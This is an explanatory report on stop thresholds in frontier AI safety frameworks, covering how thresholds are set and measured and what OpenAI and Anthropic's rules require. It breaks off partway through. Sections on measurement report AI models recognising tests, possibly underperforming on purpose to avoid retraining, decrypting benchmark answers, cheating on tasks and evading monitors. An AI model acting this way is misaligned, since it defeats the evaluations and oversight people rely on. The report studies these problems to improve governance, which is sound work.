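# Stop thresholds and post-incident revision of AI governance policies

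## What is a stop threshold, and what can it stop?

A stop threshold is a condition, fixed in advance, under which an organisation that builds or uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system must pause, end or not begin an activity involving that system. Under a threshold xAI had for releases in 2025, the company, which makes the Grok models, would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry. If a new model answered two in twenty, that result would meet the stop threshold, and the executive in charge of releases would call off the launch. Training, research and the company's older products would continue.

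### The basic terms

Developers of the most capable models usually publish such rules in a safety framework, a document that explains how the company assesses and responds to severe risks from its models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks, including xAI's, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as limiting access, monitoring use, protecting the model against theft or training it to refuse requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had set a capability threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological,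 radiological or nuclear weapons.

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, whatever the model can do. Risk depends on deployment as well as capability. A model that can plan cyberattacks poses little risk on a sealed network with a few vetted users, while a weaker model may pose more if anyone can download it. To check a risk threshold, a developer has to estimate residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. It may also argue from marginal risk, which is the risk its system adds to that already posed by other developers' systems. xAI's one-in-twenty threshold measures how well one safeguard, refusal, holds up. It isn't a capability threshold, because a model with dangerous knowledge could pass by refusing to share it, and it isn't quite a risk threshold, because it measures only that safeguard and not the likelihood and severity of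 harm.

A complete rule names a decision owner, the person or body with the authority and duty to decide how to act on the measurement. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the decision owner for releases was the chief executive or someone the chief executive designated. A complete rule also has a restart condition, which is what someone must show before the activity may resume. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, for example, if a model in training turned out to be as capable as one that needed a higher standard of security, the company would pause the training until it had put that standard in place and established that it was sufficient.

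An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a set boundary, and a near miss is one in which people narrowly avoided harm. The US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) use a narrower definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's name for AI in general.) They count an action as a "control incident" only if it was significant, an AI agent (a system that acts by itself towards a goal) took it without instruction, and it compromised the operator's rules or security measures. If an attacker steers the agent with planted text, the agencies treat the action as instructed and so exclude it.

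A corrective action removes the cause of an incident. If an agent damages a server, for example, closing the route it used to reach the server is a corrective action, while rebuilding the server is only a repair. A developer builds a model, a deployer puts it to use, and a supplier provides an AI system or service to someone else, though one company can do all three.

### What a stop can apply to

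The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (October 2023) lists several stages at which a developer might need safeguards before going further: continued training, small-scale use inside the company, public release, the addition of tools or internet access, and irreversible release, in which the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. A developer can stop at any of these points. It can also stop a single run or withdraw a product already on sale, and a customer can stop using a service it has bought. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that training produces; anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

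| Activity that stops | Main cost of stopping | What the stop leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| One test or training run | Computing time and a delay for one team | The model, and anything an agent has already done outside the test |
| All training of a model | A late product, and staff and computers to reassign | The weights so far, which a thief could still copy |
| Use inside the company | Staff lose a tool and research may slow | The weights, and work already done with the model |
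| Public release | Late revenue and ground lost to rivals | Use inside the company, with its own risks |
| Operation of a released product | Disruption for every customer who relies on it | Harm already done |
| One feature, such as web access | The loss of that function | The rest of the product |
| A purchased service | The buyer needs a substitute or goes without | The supplier's service to everyone else |

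Stopping one run is usually the least disruptive of these, and with agents it may also be the most urgent. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity rapidly and, as a separate stage, to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes. Speed matters because an agent under test can affect outside parties, and ending the run does not undo those effects.

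Stopping a system becomes more disruptive as more people come to depend on it. Withholding an unreleased model disappoints investors and perhaps some waiting customers. Withdrawing a released one can break other companies' products overnight, which is why the UK government suggested warning existing customers that access might shrink and drawing up contingency plans for them. A company will probably find it harder to decide on a stop the later it comes. It can limit the disruption by stopping only one feature. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company, as an interim measure, to block certain responses or switch to a less capable model in one subject area while leaving the rest of the service running.

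Most stops are reversible. A paused run can resume, and a delayed release can go ahead later. Under the same policy, Anthropic could replace a model with a less capable one and bring the first one back once its safeguards met the standard. The exception is deleting a model's weights, which Anthropic listed as a last resort if it could not protect them from theft.

Some of the activities, however, cannot be reversed. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, and users may be able to remove the safeguards, so any stop threshold for such a model has to apply before release. The UK government concluded more generally that developers should deploy in small or reversible ways first, so that they can notice harm before it grows too large or becomes unavoidable.

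A stop also has to match the harm. The framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, requires it to restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of safeguards against misuse, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. Cancelling a release does little to prevent theft, since the weights are still on the company's computers. Nor does it protect anyone from what the model does when the company's own staff use it. A buyer can stop less than any developer can, because switching off the service on its own premises does not stop the supplier's training or its sales to others.

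### Thresholds that stop nothing by themselves

Many of the "thresholds" that developers publish are weaker triggers than stop thresholds. A trigger is any observed event or measurement that obliges someone to act, and the action may be a review or a new safeguard. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that a capability threshold "tells us when we need to upgrade our protections".

Amazon's framework had the usual order of steps. If tests show that a model has crossed a critical capability threshold, the development team applies safeguards and the company tests the model again with them on. It holds back the release only if the safeguards fail to contain the risk, and does so until it finds better ones. A stop therefore requires finding both that the model is capable enough to be dangerous and that its safeguards are inadequate. A developer that always judges its safeguards adequate can cross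 every capability threshold on its list without ever stopping.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, had a threshold that could stop development only indirectly. If a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming ability, the company would have to add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities to its policy. It would halt development only if those tests were not ready by then.

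Meta's framework came closer to a plain stop threshold. It labelled one level of risk "Do not release" and the level above it "Stop development", but the upper level applied only if Meta could not mitigate the risk.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine of the twelve frameworks as having some condition for halting deployment, and eight as having one for halting development. These counts are generous. The text quoted for NVIDIA, one of the eight, refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but doesn't specify when that would be. The passage quoted for Google DeepMind gives examples of when further development would be acceptable, so the reader has to infer when it would stop. Several companies have revised their rules since that comparison, but the same test works on any version: under a stop threshold, the activity stops once the measurement comes in,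 even if nobody does anything more.

### Where the idea came from

METR proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023. Anthropic published the first, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight later versions, the newest numbered 3.4. The UK government's paper followed in October, shortly before the AI Safety Summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November. It recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards for each, and prepare to pause training or reduce access to a released model if they reached a threshold without those safeguards in place. The government presented these as emerging practices that developers could choose from, and made none of them compulsory.

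OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had two real stops, one on deployment and one on development. The company scored each model's risk before and after safeguards. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, it could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below.

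The promise became international in May 2024, when sixteen organisations at a summit in Seoul signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024): the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI; South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi; Canada's Cohere; France's Mistral AI; and China's Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

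The signatories committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to continue developing and deploying a model only if they assessed that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. "In the extreme", they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. This commitment creates a stop threshold in the full sense because it applies to the risk that remains after safeguards and covers development as well as release.

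The commitments are voluntary, and their weak point is that each organisation chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Organisations set the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", such as their home governments, where appropriate. They may define a threshold by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as somebody can assess whether the model has breached it. They may also change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

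Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Twelve of the twenty had one by the end of that year. METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Those six had no published threshold against which an outsider could check the Seoul promise.

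Most organisations that use AI signed nothing at Seoul and will never train a model of that kind, but they can use two general documents. The first is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, a voluntary guide for those who design, develop, use or evaluate AI systems. NIST (2023) sorted the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A successor, which NIST (2026) released in draft for public comment on 9 December, keeps the same four. The second is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that ISO (2023), the International Organization for Standardization, issued jointly with its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC. It contains requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, monitoring, audits and corrective actions by which an organisation runs its use of AI. The standard applies to organisations of any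 size that provide or use AI products or services. An outside body can audit a company and certify it against the standard, and ISO (2025) has since added rules for the certifiers. ISO lets each organisation choose its detailed management processes, so a certificate shows that a company has a system for managing AI, but a buyer still has to ask what would make the company stop.

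## How is a threshold chosen and measured?

To set a stop threshold, a company first names the harm it fears, describes how its system could cause that harm, and decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then chooses a measurable indicator, sets an alarm level below the level it considers dangerous, and decides in advance what it will do when a measurement reaches the alarm. Few developers have worked this way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the published thresholds as ad hoc, thinly justified and hard for outsiders to check, partly because companies often rely on private tests.

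### Naming the harm and tracing its causes

A threshold needs to state the size of the harm, because "misuse" alone is too vague to set a limit on. For the gravest cases, recent laws in California and New York set that size at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A firm that uses an AI agent to pay invoices would choose a smaller harm, such as a payment of more than $100,000 to the wrong account.

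A threshold also needs to specify the period over which harm is counted and which causes count. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that a twelve-month window suits a company's yearly planning but leaves out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They suggest that a threshold might count the harm criminals do with a model but not the hardship of workers it displaces. Where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime, they would usually count only the increase, so the choice of baseline matters. A developer that compares its model with a world already containing its rivals' next models may find that its own adds almost no risk. If every developer reasons this way, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

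The next step is to build a risk model, which breaks the route from the AI system to the harm into stages that someone can estimate. Nuclear and aviation engineers draw event trees, which follow a first failure forward to its consequences, and fault trees, which work back from an accident to its possible causes. AI companies are less thorough. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

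Anterola and colleagues built a risk model for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 break-ins a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 3%, and changes nothing else, adds $100 million. Most attacks succeed only if several stages succeed in turn, so modest gains in ability at each stage compound. If an attacker's chance at each of five stages rises from 80% to 90%, the chance of completing all five rises from 33% to 59%.

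The last part of the calculation scales the harm by how widely the developer releases the model. On the authors' central assumptions, a developer whose model can carry out a whole network intrusion would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the level under open public access to keep the added harm from exceeding $1 billion a year. The authors chose the attack volumes, success rates and release factors themselves and present the result as a target for auditors to check, so the 1.5% is not a finding. They judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

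### Setting the tolerable risk

How much risk to tolerate is a value judgement, but older industries have set numerical limits. US aviation regulators allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators differ widely in the yearly likelihood they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people, from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

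Koessler and colleagues argue that AI developers should have numerical risk thresholds. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may guard against an ability that turns out to be harmless. Measuring every danger in deaths and dollars lets a company compare its measures against cyberattacks with its measures against biological weapons. A risk threshold also requires the company to act on a risk estimate it might otherwise ignore, while leaving it free to find better safeguards as the technology changes. If the company sets the limit in advance, it can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

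The main argument against numerical limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. A general-purpose model also has more uses than its developer can foresee or fairly be held responsible for, so somebody has to decide which harms count. People also disagree about how to value a life and how cautious to be under uncertainty.

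A company that can no longer move a numerical limit may also be tempted to bias the estimate it compares with that limit. Unless someone outside the company checks the figures, much of the advantage of fixing the limit in advance is then lost. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or having separate experts assess separate stages of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to bias the total.

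They conclude that developers should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but should base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. That advice has held up, since two years later Anterola and colleagues had only rough assumptions to put into their formula for cyberattacks.

For an ordinary commercial loss, a company can find the limit by arithmetic. Suppose stopping an AI service costs $50,000 a day and a severe failure would cost $2 million. Stopping pays when the expected loss from a day's operation exceeds the cost of a day's stop:

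chance of failure × $2,000,000 > $50,000

chance of failure > 50,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.025, or 2.5% a day

This assumes that stopping removes the risk, and that the company bears the whole loss and can survive it. A service with a daily risk of severe failure of exactly 2.5% has a 53% chance of at least one such failure within thirty days. A company with large reserves can accept those odds, because over many months the money it saves by keeping the service running offsets the money it loses to failures.

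This reasoning fails when the loss is catastrophic. An average over many months doesn't help a company that the first failure bankrupts, or people it kills. Much of the damage may also fall on outsiders, whose losses the company's calculation leaves out. As the possible loss grows, the break-even point soon drops below anything a company can measure. With a loss of $1 billion, stopping pays once the daily chance of failure exceeds 0.005%, or one in 20,000. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is lower than that, the company would need about 60,000 days (164 years) without a failure.

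If nobody can defend an estimate of the loss, the formula only returns the guess that someone put into it. The organisation then does better to set the limit first, based on how much harm it may impose on others, and to accept the losses from stopping when that limit is reached. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider safety margin for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. Dutch nuclear regulators have built this into their rule for large accidents, which requires an accident ten times as deadly to be a hundred times less likely.

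### Choosing the indicators

A company can't measure risk directly, so it has to track proxies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) adapts two kinds from other industries. A key risk indicator is a measurable signal of how large a danger is. For an AI developer, this is usually a model's score on a test of a dangerous ability, but it can also be external, such as a rise in criminals' use of AI. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Examples are the number of times a month that users get around a model's refusals and the kind of thief the company can protect its model weights against.

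Risk indicators and control indicators are paired in if-then statements. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the company must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Fixing any two of the tolerable risk, the risk indicator and the control indicator determines the third, so a company that tolerates a 1% chance and has a model at 60% can work out how strong its security must be. If it can't reach that level, it must pause development until it can. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice the model's level of ability is the main thing they can adjust.

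Justifying the 60% is the difficult part. Campos and colleagues propose asking experts which tasks a model would have to perform before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company by ten percentage points. Those tasks then become the test, so its scores relate to a real-world risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, instead bases its indicator on how long tasks take humans. A model reaches one cyberattack tier when it has a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

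Some developers name a test without setting a threshold score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites a framework that lists public biology tests without indicating what accuracy would cause concern. Such a policy lets whoever reads the result decide afterwards whether it matters.

Anterola and colleagues apply three criteria to candidate indicators. The best current models must not already be near the maximum score, other researchers must have repeated the results, and the test must resemble the actual danger. They choose a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and would require stronger safeguards as soon as a model completes the whole attack at a measurable rate. No model released before 2026 had done so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. The test resembled the actual danger well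 but only partly met the replication criterion, because independent researchers had not yet repeated the results.

### How many tests are enough?

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Anterola and colleagues calculate that two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%. They would act when the lower end of that range rises above zero, which happens after even a single complete success. The upper end deserves at least as much attention, because a model that fails all ten attempts may still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

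The same problem affects anyone who tests a product before launch. Say a company runs 1,000 tests of a chatbot and sees no severe failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The highest rate that a company can't exclude at 95% confidence is the one at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

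Statisticians shorten this to the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* clean tests. If people then use the chatbot 100,000 times a day, a rate of 0.3% means 300 severe failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the company can't determine it from these tests. To be confident of no more than one severe failure a day, the company would need about 300,000 clean tests.

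Even these figures are optimistic. They hold only if the tests are independent, if they resemble what users will do, and if the testers notice every failure. A thousand variations on the same twenty questions give much less evidence than a thousand independent tests.

### Why a measurement can mislead

Running more tests reduces random error but doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Tests of AI models fail in several ways.

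Testers may fail to draw out what the model can do. Researchers call this drawing-out "elicitation", and it covers the model's instructions, tools, surrounding software and computing time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older Anthropic model, solved 33% of a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. In the simulated network attack, giving models 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that they read and write) instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If a threshold doesn't fix the computing budget, a model could therefore stay below it in testing and cross it when given a larger budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes more generally that a claim about a model's abilities, without an account of the elicitation, is only a claim about one test set-up.

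The model may also recognise the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to classify 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three companies' model families the newest scored highest. The real-use records came from public sources, which may not match any developer's actual traffic. The results also show only that models can tell the difference when asked, and they may never do so unprompted.

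A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently, and any change could make its score too low or too high. *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, describes how a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities because a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases that would raise the score, in which a model set to find obscure facts on the web worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

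In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how safely six models behaved in tests and in comparable real use. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models behaved less safely in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. A model that misreads the purpose of a test may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

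Newer models may be more sensitive to being told plainly that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The post covers one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. The added line also hints at what the test measures, so the result may be more consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's than it first appears.

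Anthropic's investigators looked inside their models and, in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, linked an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures from the company's documentation. It objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the behaviour, or in which direction, so nobody can correct the results for it.

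Benchmarks also become saturated, which means the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Campos and colleagues chose Cybench for their fictional threshold in February 2025. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues excluded the test because it was saturated. A company that had adopted the 60% threshold would have received a warning, but could not then have used Cybench to tell how much more dangerous the next model was.

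Even when a test is new to the model and the model doesn't act differently because it is being tested, the test differs from real use. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but they don't show whether a model can produce the working plan an attacker needs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts, from experiments on less sensitive subjects, that relying on multiple-choice tests will misstate the risk from a model's knowledge of weapons and hacking. Nobody can check every such difference before release, because users later connect a model to tools and software that didn't exist during testing.

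### Setting the alarm and fixing the response

Because of these errors, the alarm level has to sit below the danger level. This safety margin has to cover measurement errors, progress between tests, and the time needed to add safeguards. Suppose a company's risk model sets the danger level at a score of 60%. If better elicitation could add 29 points, as it did for Claude Sonnet 3.5, a measured 31% may already mean danger. If the AI model could also gain 10 points before the next test, the alarm belongs at about 21%. An elicitation gain found on programming problems may not carry over to another test, so the company would have to measure its own.

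More frequent testing allows a narrower margin. Under METR's template, a developer runs quick tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, after each later phase of training, and before giving the model new tools or expanding staff access. The template also calls for margins that depend on how uncertain the results are.

Campos and colleagues want tests to produce an upper estimate of a model's ability, with testers working as hard to elicit it as a real attacker would. OpenAI shares the concern that tests may underestimate ability. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company regards the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

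Requiring a company to act unless tests show that its model is not dangerous reverses the usual burden of proof. Ordinarily a company acts when tests show that a model is dangerous, so a weak test makes release more likely. Under the reversed rule, a weak test leads to more caution, which gives the company a reason to pay for a better one. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate on some attack. If a model fails all ten attempts, the company still can't conclude that it is below the threshold, because at 95% confidence its true success rate could be as high as 26%. The model would have to fail 29 times in a row before the company could rule out a rate of 10% or more at the same confidence level.

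Requiring safeguards whenever tests can't rule out a dangerous capability produces false alarms. Some models will carry safeguards they don't need, and they will refuse requests from legitimate users such as security researchers. Once a benchmark is saturated, it can't rule anything out, so the rule applies to every new model until somebody builds a harder test. These false alarms seem acceptable when the possible harm is irreversible, but not when it is as minor as a clumsy email.

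The strictness of the rule also depends on the standard for ruling something out. OpenAI does not quantify its safety margins and makes the final determination by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, which leaves room for the motivated reasoning that a threshold should prevent. A stricter version would specify the test, computing budget, number of attempts and confidence level in advance.

The company also has to decide how it will respond before it sees a result. It can attach different actions to different thresholds. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a lower threshold might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests, while crossing a higher one would rule out going ahead under any circumstances. Each action also needs a control indicator, so that somebody can check whether the new safeguards work. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers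 do most of this before the final training run begins, because strong security takes a long time to build and a company with a release date in view is under pressure to compromise.

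## What do the leading developers' own rules say must stop?

The leading developers' rules mostly require safeguards first, and a stop only if the developer judges those safeguards inadequate. The clearest exception is in OpenAI's rules, which require the company to halt development of the most dangerous models until it has specified how to protect them. Anthropic's policy no longer contains any threshold at which the company must stop regardless of what its rivals do.

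Companies often rewrite these documents, so the dates matter. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since July, as the current one in a version list last updated on 2 December 2026. The latest version of OpenAI's main framework is dated April 2025. OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026, although it had announced a revision in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The other companies' rules are described below as they stood in 2025.

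### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, for models that create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

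In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole production cycle through laboratory equipment without human help. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

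When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must secure it during development and may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour before using it at large scale inside the company. For self-improvement, however, the framework's table of responses lists only security controls, because OpenAI treats High there as an early sign that research may be starting to accelerate.

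At Critical, OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. Until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". This is a true stop threshold in all three areas. The restart condition is weak because OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard. Development may then continue if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the April 2025 version, noted that the responses to Critical were still unspecified.

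OpenAI described such a standard for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, in the announcement that designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) requires safeguards at this level to robustly prevent malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or attacking such systems from start to finish. The safeguards must also quickly detect and contain harmful, unauthorised actions by the model, both in development and after release. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

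Both requirements describe results, but neither sets a maximum failure rate. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks when testers used tricks to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the published rules don't determine whether 91.5% is enough.

When OpenAI must stop therefore depends mostly on what "sufficiently minimize" means. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. The framework requires the company to choose how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. But OpenAI sets those levels case by case, and the possible safeguards in the framework's appendix are only examples. The company's internal advisory group must also try to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive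 as possible" while still reducing the risk, which gives it a reason to prefer adding a safeguard to stopping.

The framework also doesn't specify whether a halt to "development" would cover small experiments, or training meant to make the model safer. In August 2026, when OpenAI thought Astra might be at Critical, it held back its largest planned training run but continued with smaller ones.

Some dangerous abilities have no threshold. OpenAI lists five of these as "Research Categories": acting over long periods without direction, deliberately doing badly on tests, surviving and copying itself, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. If a model showed that it could copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, the listed response would be to make that ability a tracked category, so OpenAI would have to write the threshold after the ability had appeared.

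### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its earlier Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, according to OpenAI (2026). The newer framework covers smaller disasters. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would meet that threshold but fall short of the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework.

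The lower figure has barely reduced the level of ability at which OpenAI acts. The new framework has three tiers each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. In the first two areas, the second and third tiers repeat the old High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. A model that fell just short of High could perhaps help someone kill 60 people, but no tier marks that level of ability.

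OpenAI has a separate scale for loss of control. At the second tier, a model performs about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. It has set no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, because it thinks monitoring models after release will handle that risk better than testing them beforehand.

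OpenAI applies the same rule to every tier. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, it does not deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. The wording on development is weaker. A model whose risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", which suggests that OpenAI is not allowed to continue developing other models, but does not explicitly require it to stop.

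The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion set the size of the harm, but not how likely it must be before the risk becomes unacceptable. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, but it publishes no maximum probability. Two assessors could therefore agree that a model had a 1% yearly chance of contributing to harm on that scale and still disagree about whether OpenAI may release it.

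OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued on 28 September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). OpenAI was still writing the framework that would codify this condition. If it adopts the condition as described, missing documentation could hold up a run even when the model is well below Critical.

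### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The policy's main table lists capability thresholds, Anthropic's plan for each, and more ambitious recommendations for every leading developer. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans regardless of what other companies do, but it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

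The table has four thresholds. The first is Anthropic's 2025 threshold for helping people with basic technical training make and use weapons, but it now covers only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections, which include filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on which users are exempt from those filters, and security measures. It expects these protections to also meet its recommendation for the industry, but doesn't guarantee it.

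The second threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world with the necessary expertise. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such models well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to succeed. That would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. Level 4 is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic's plan for itself falls short of this recommendation. The company promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting such threats.

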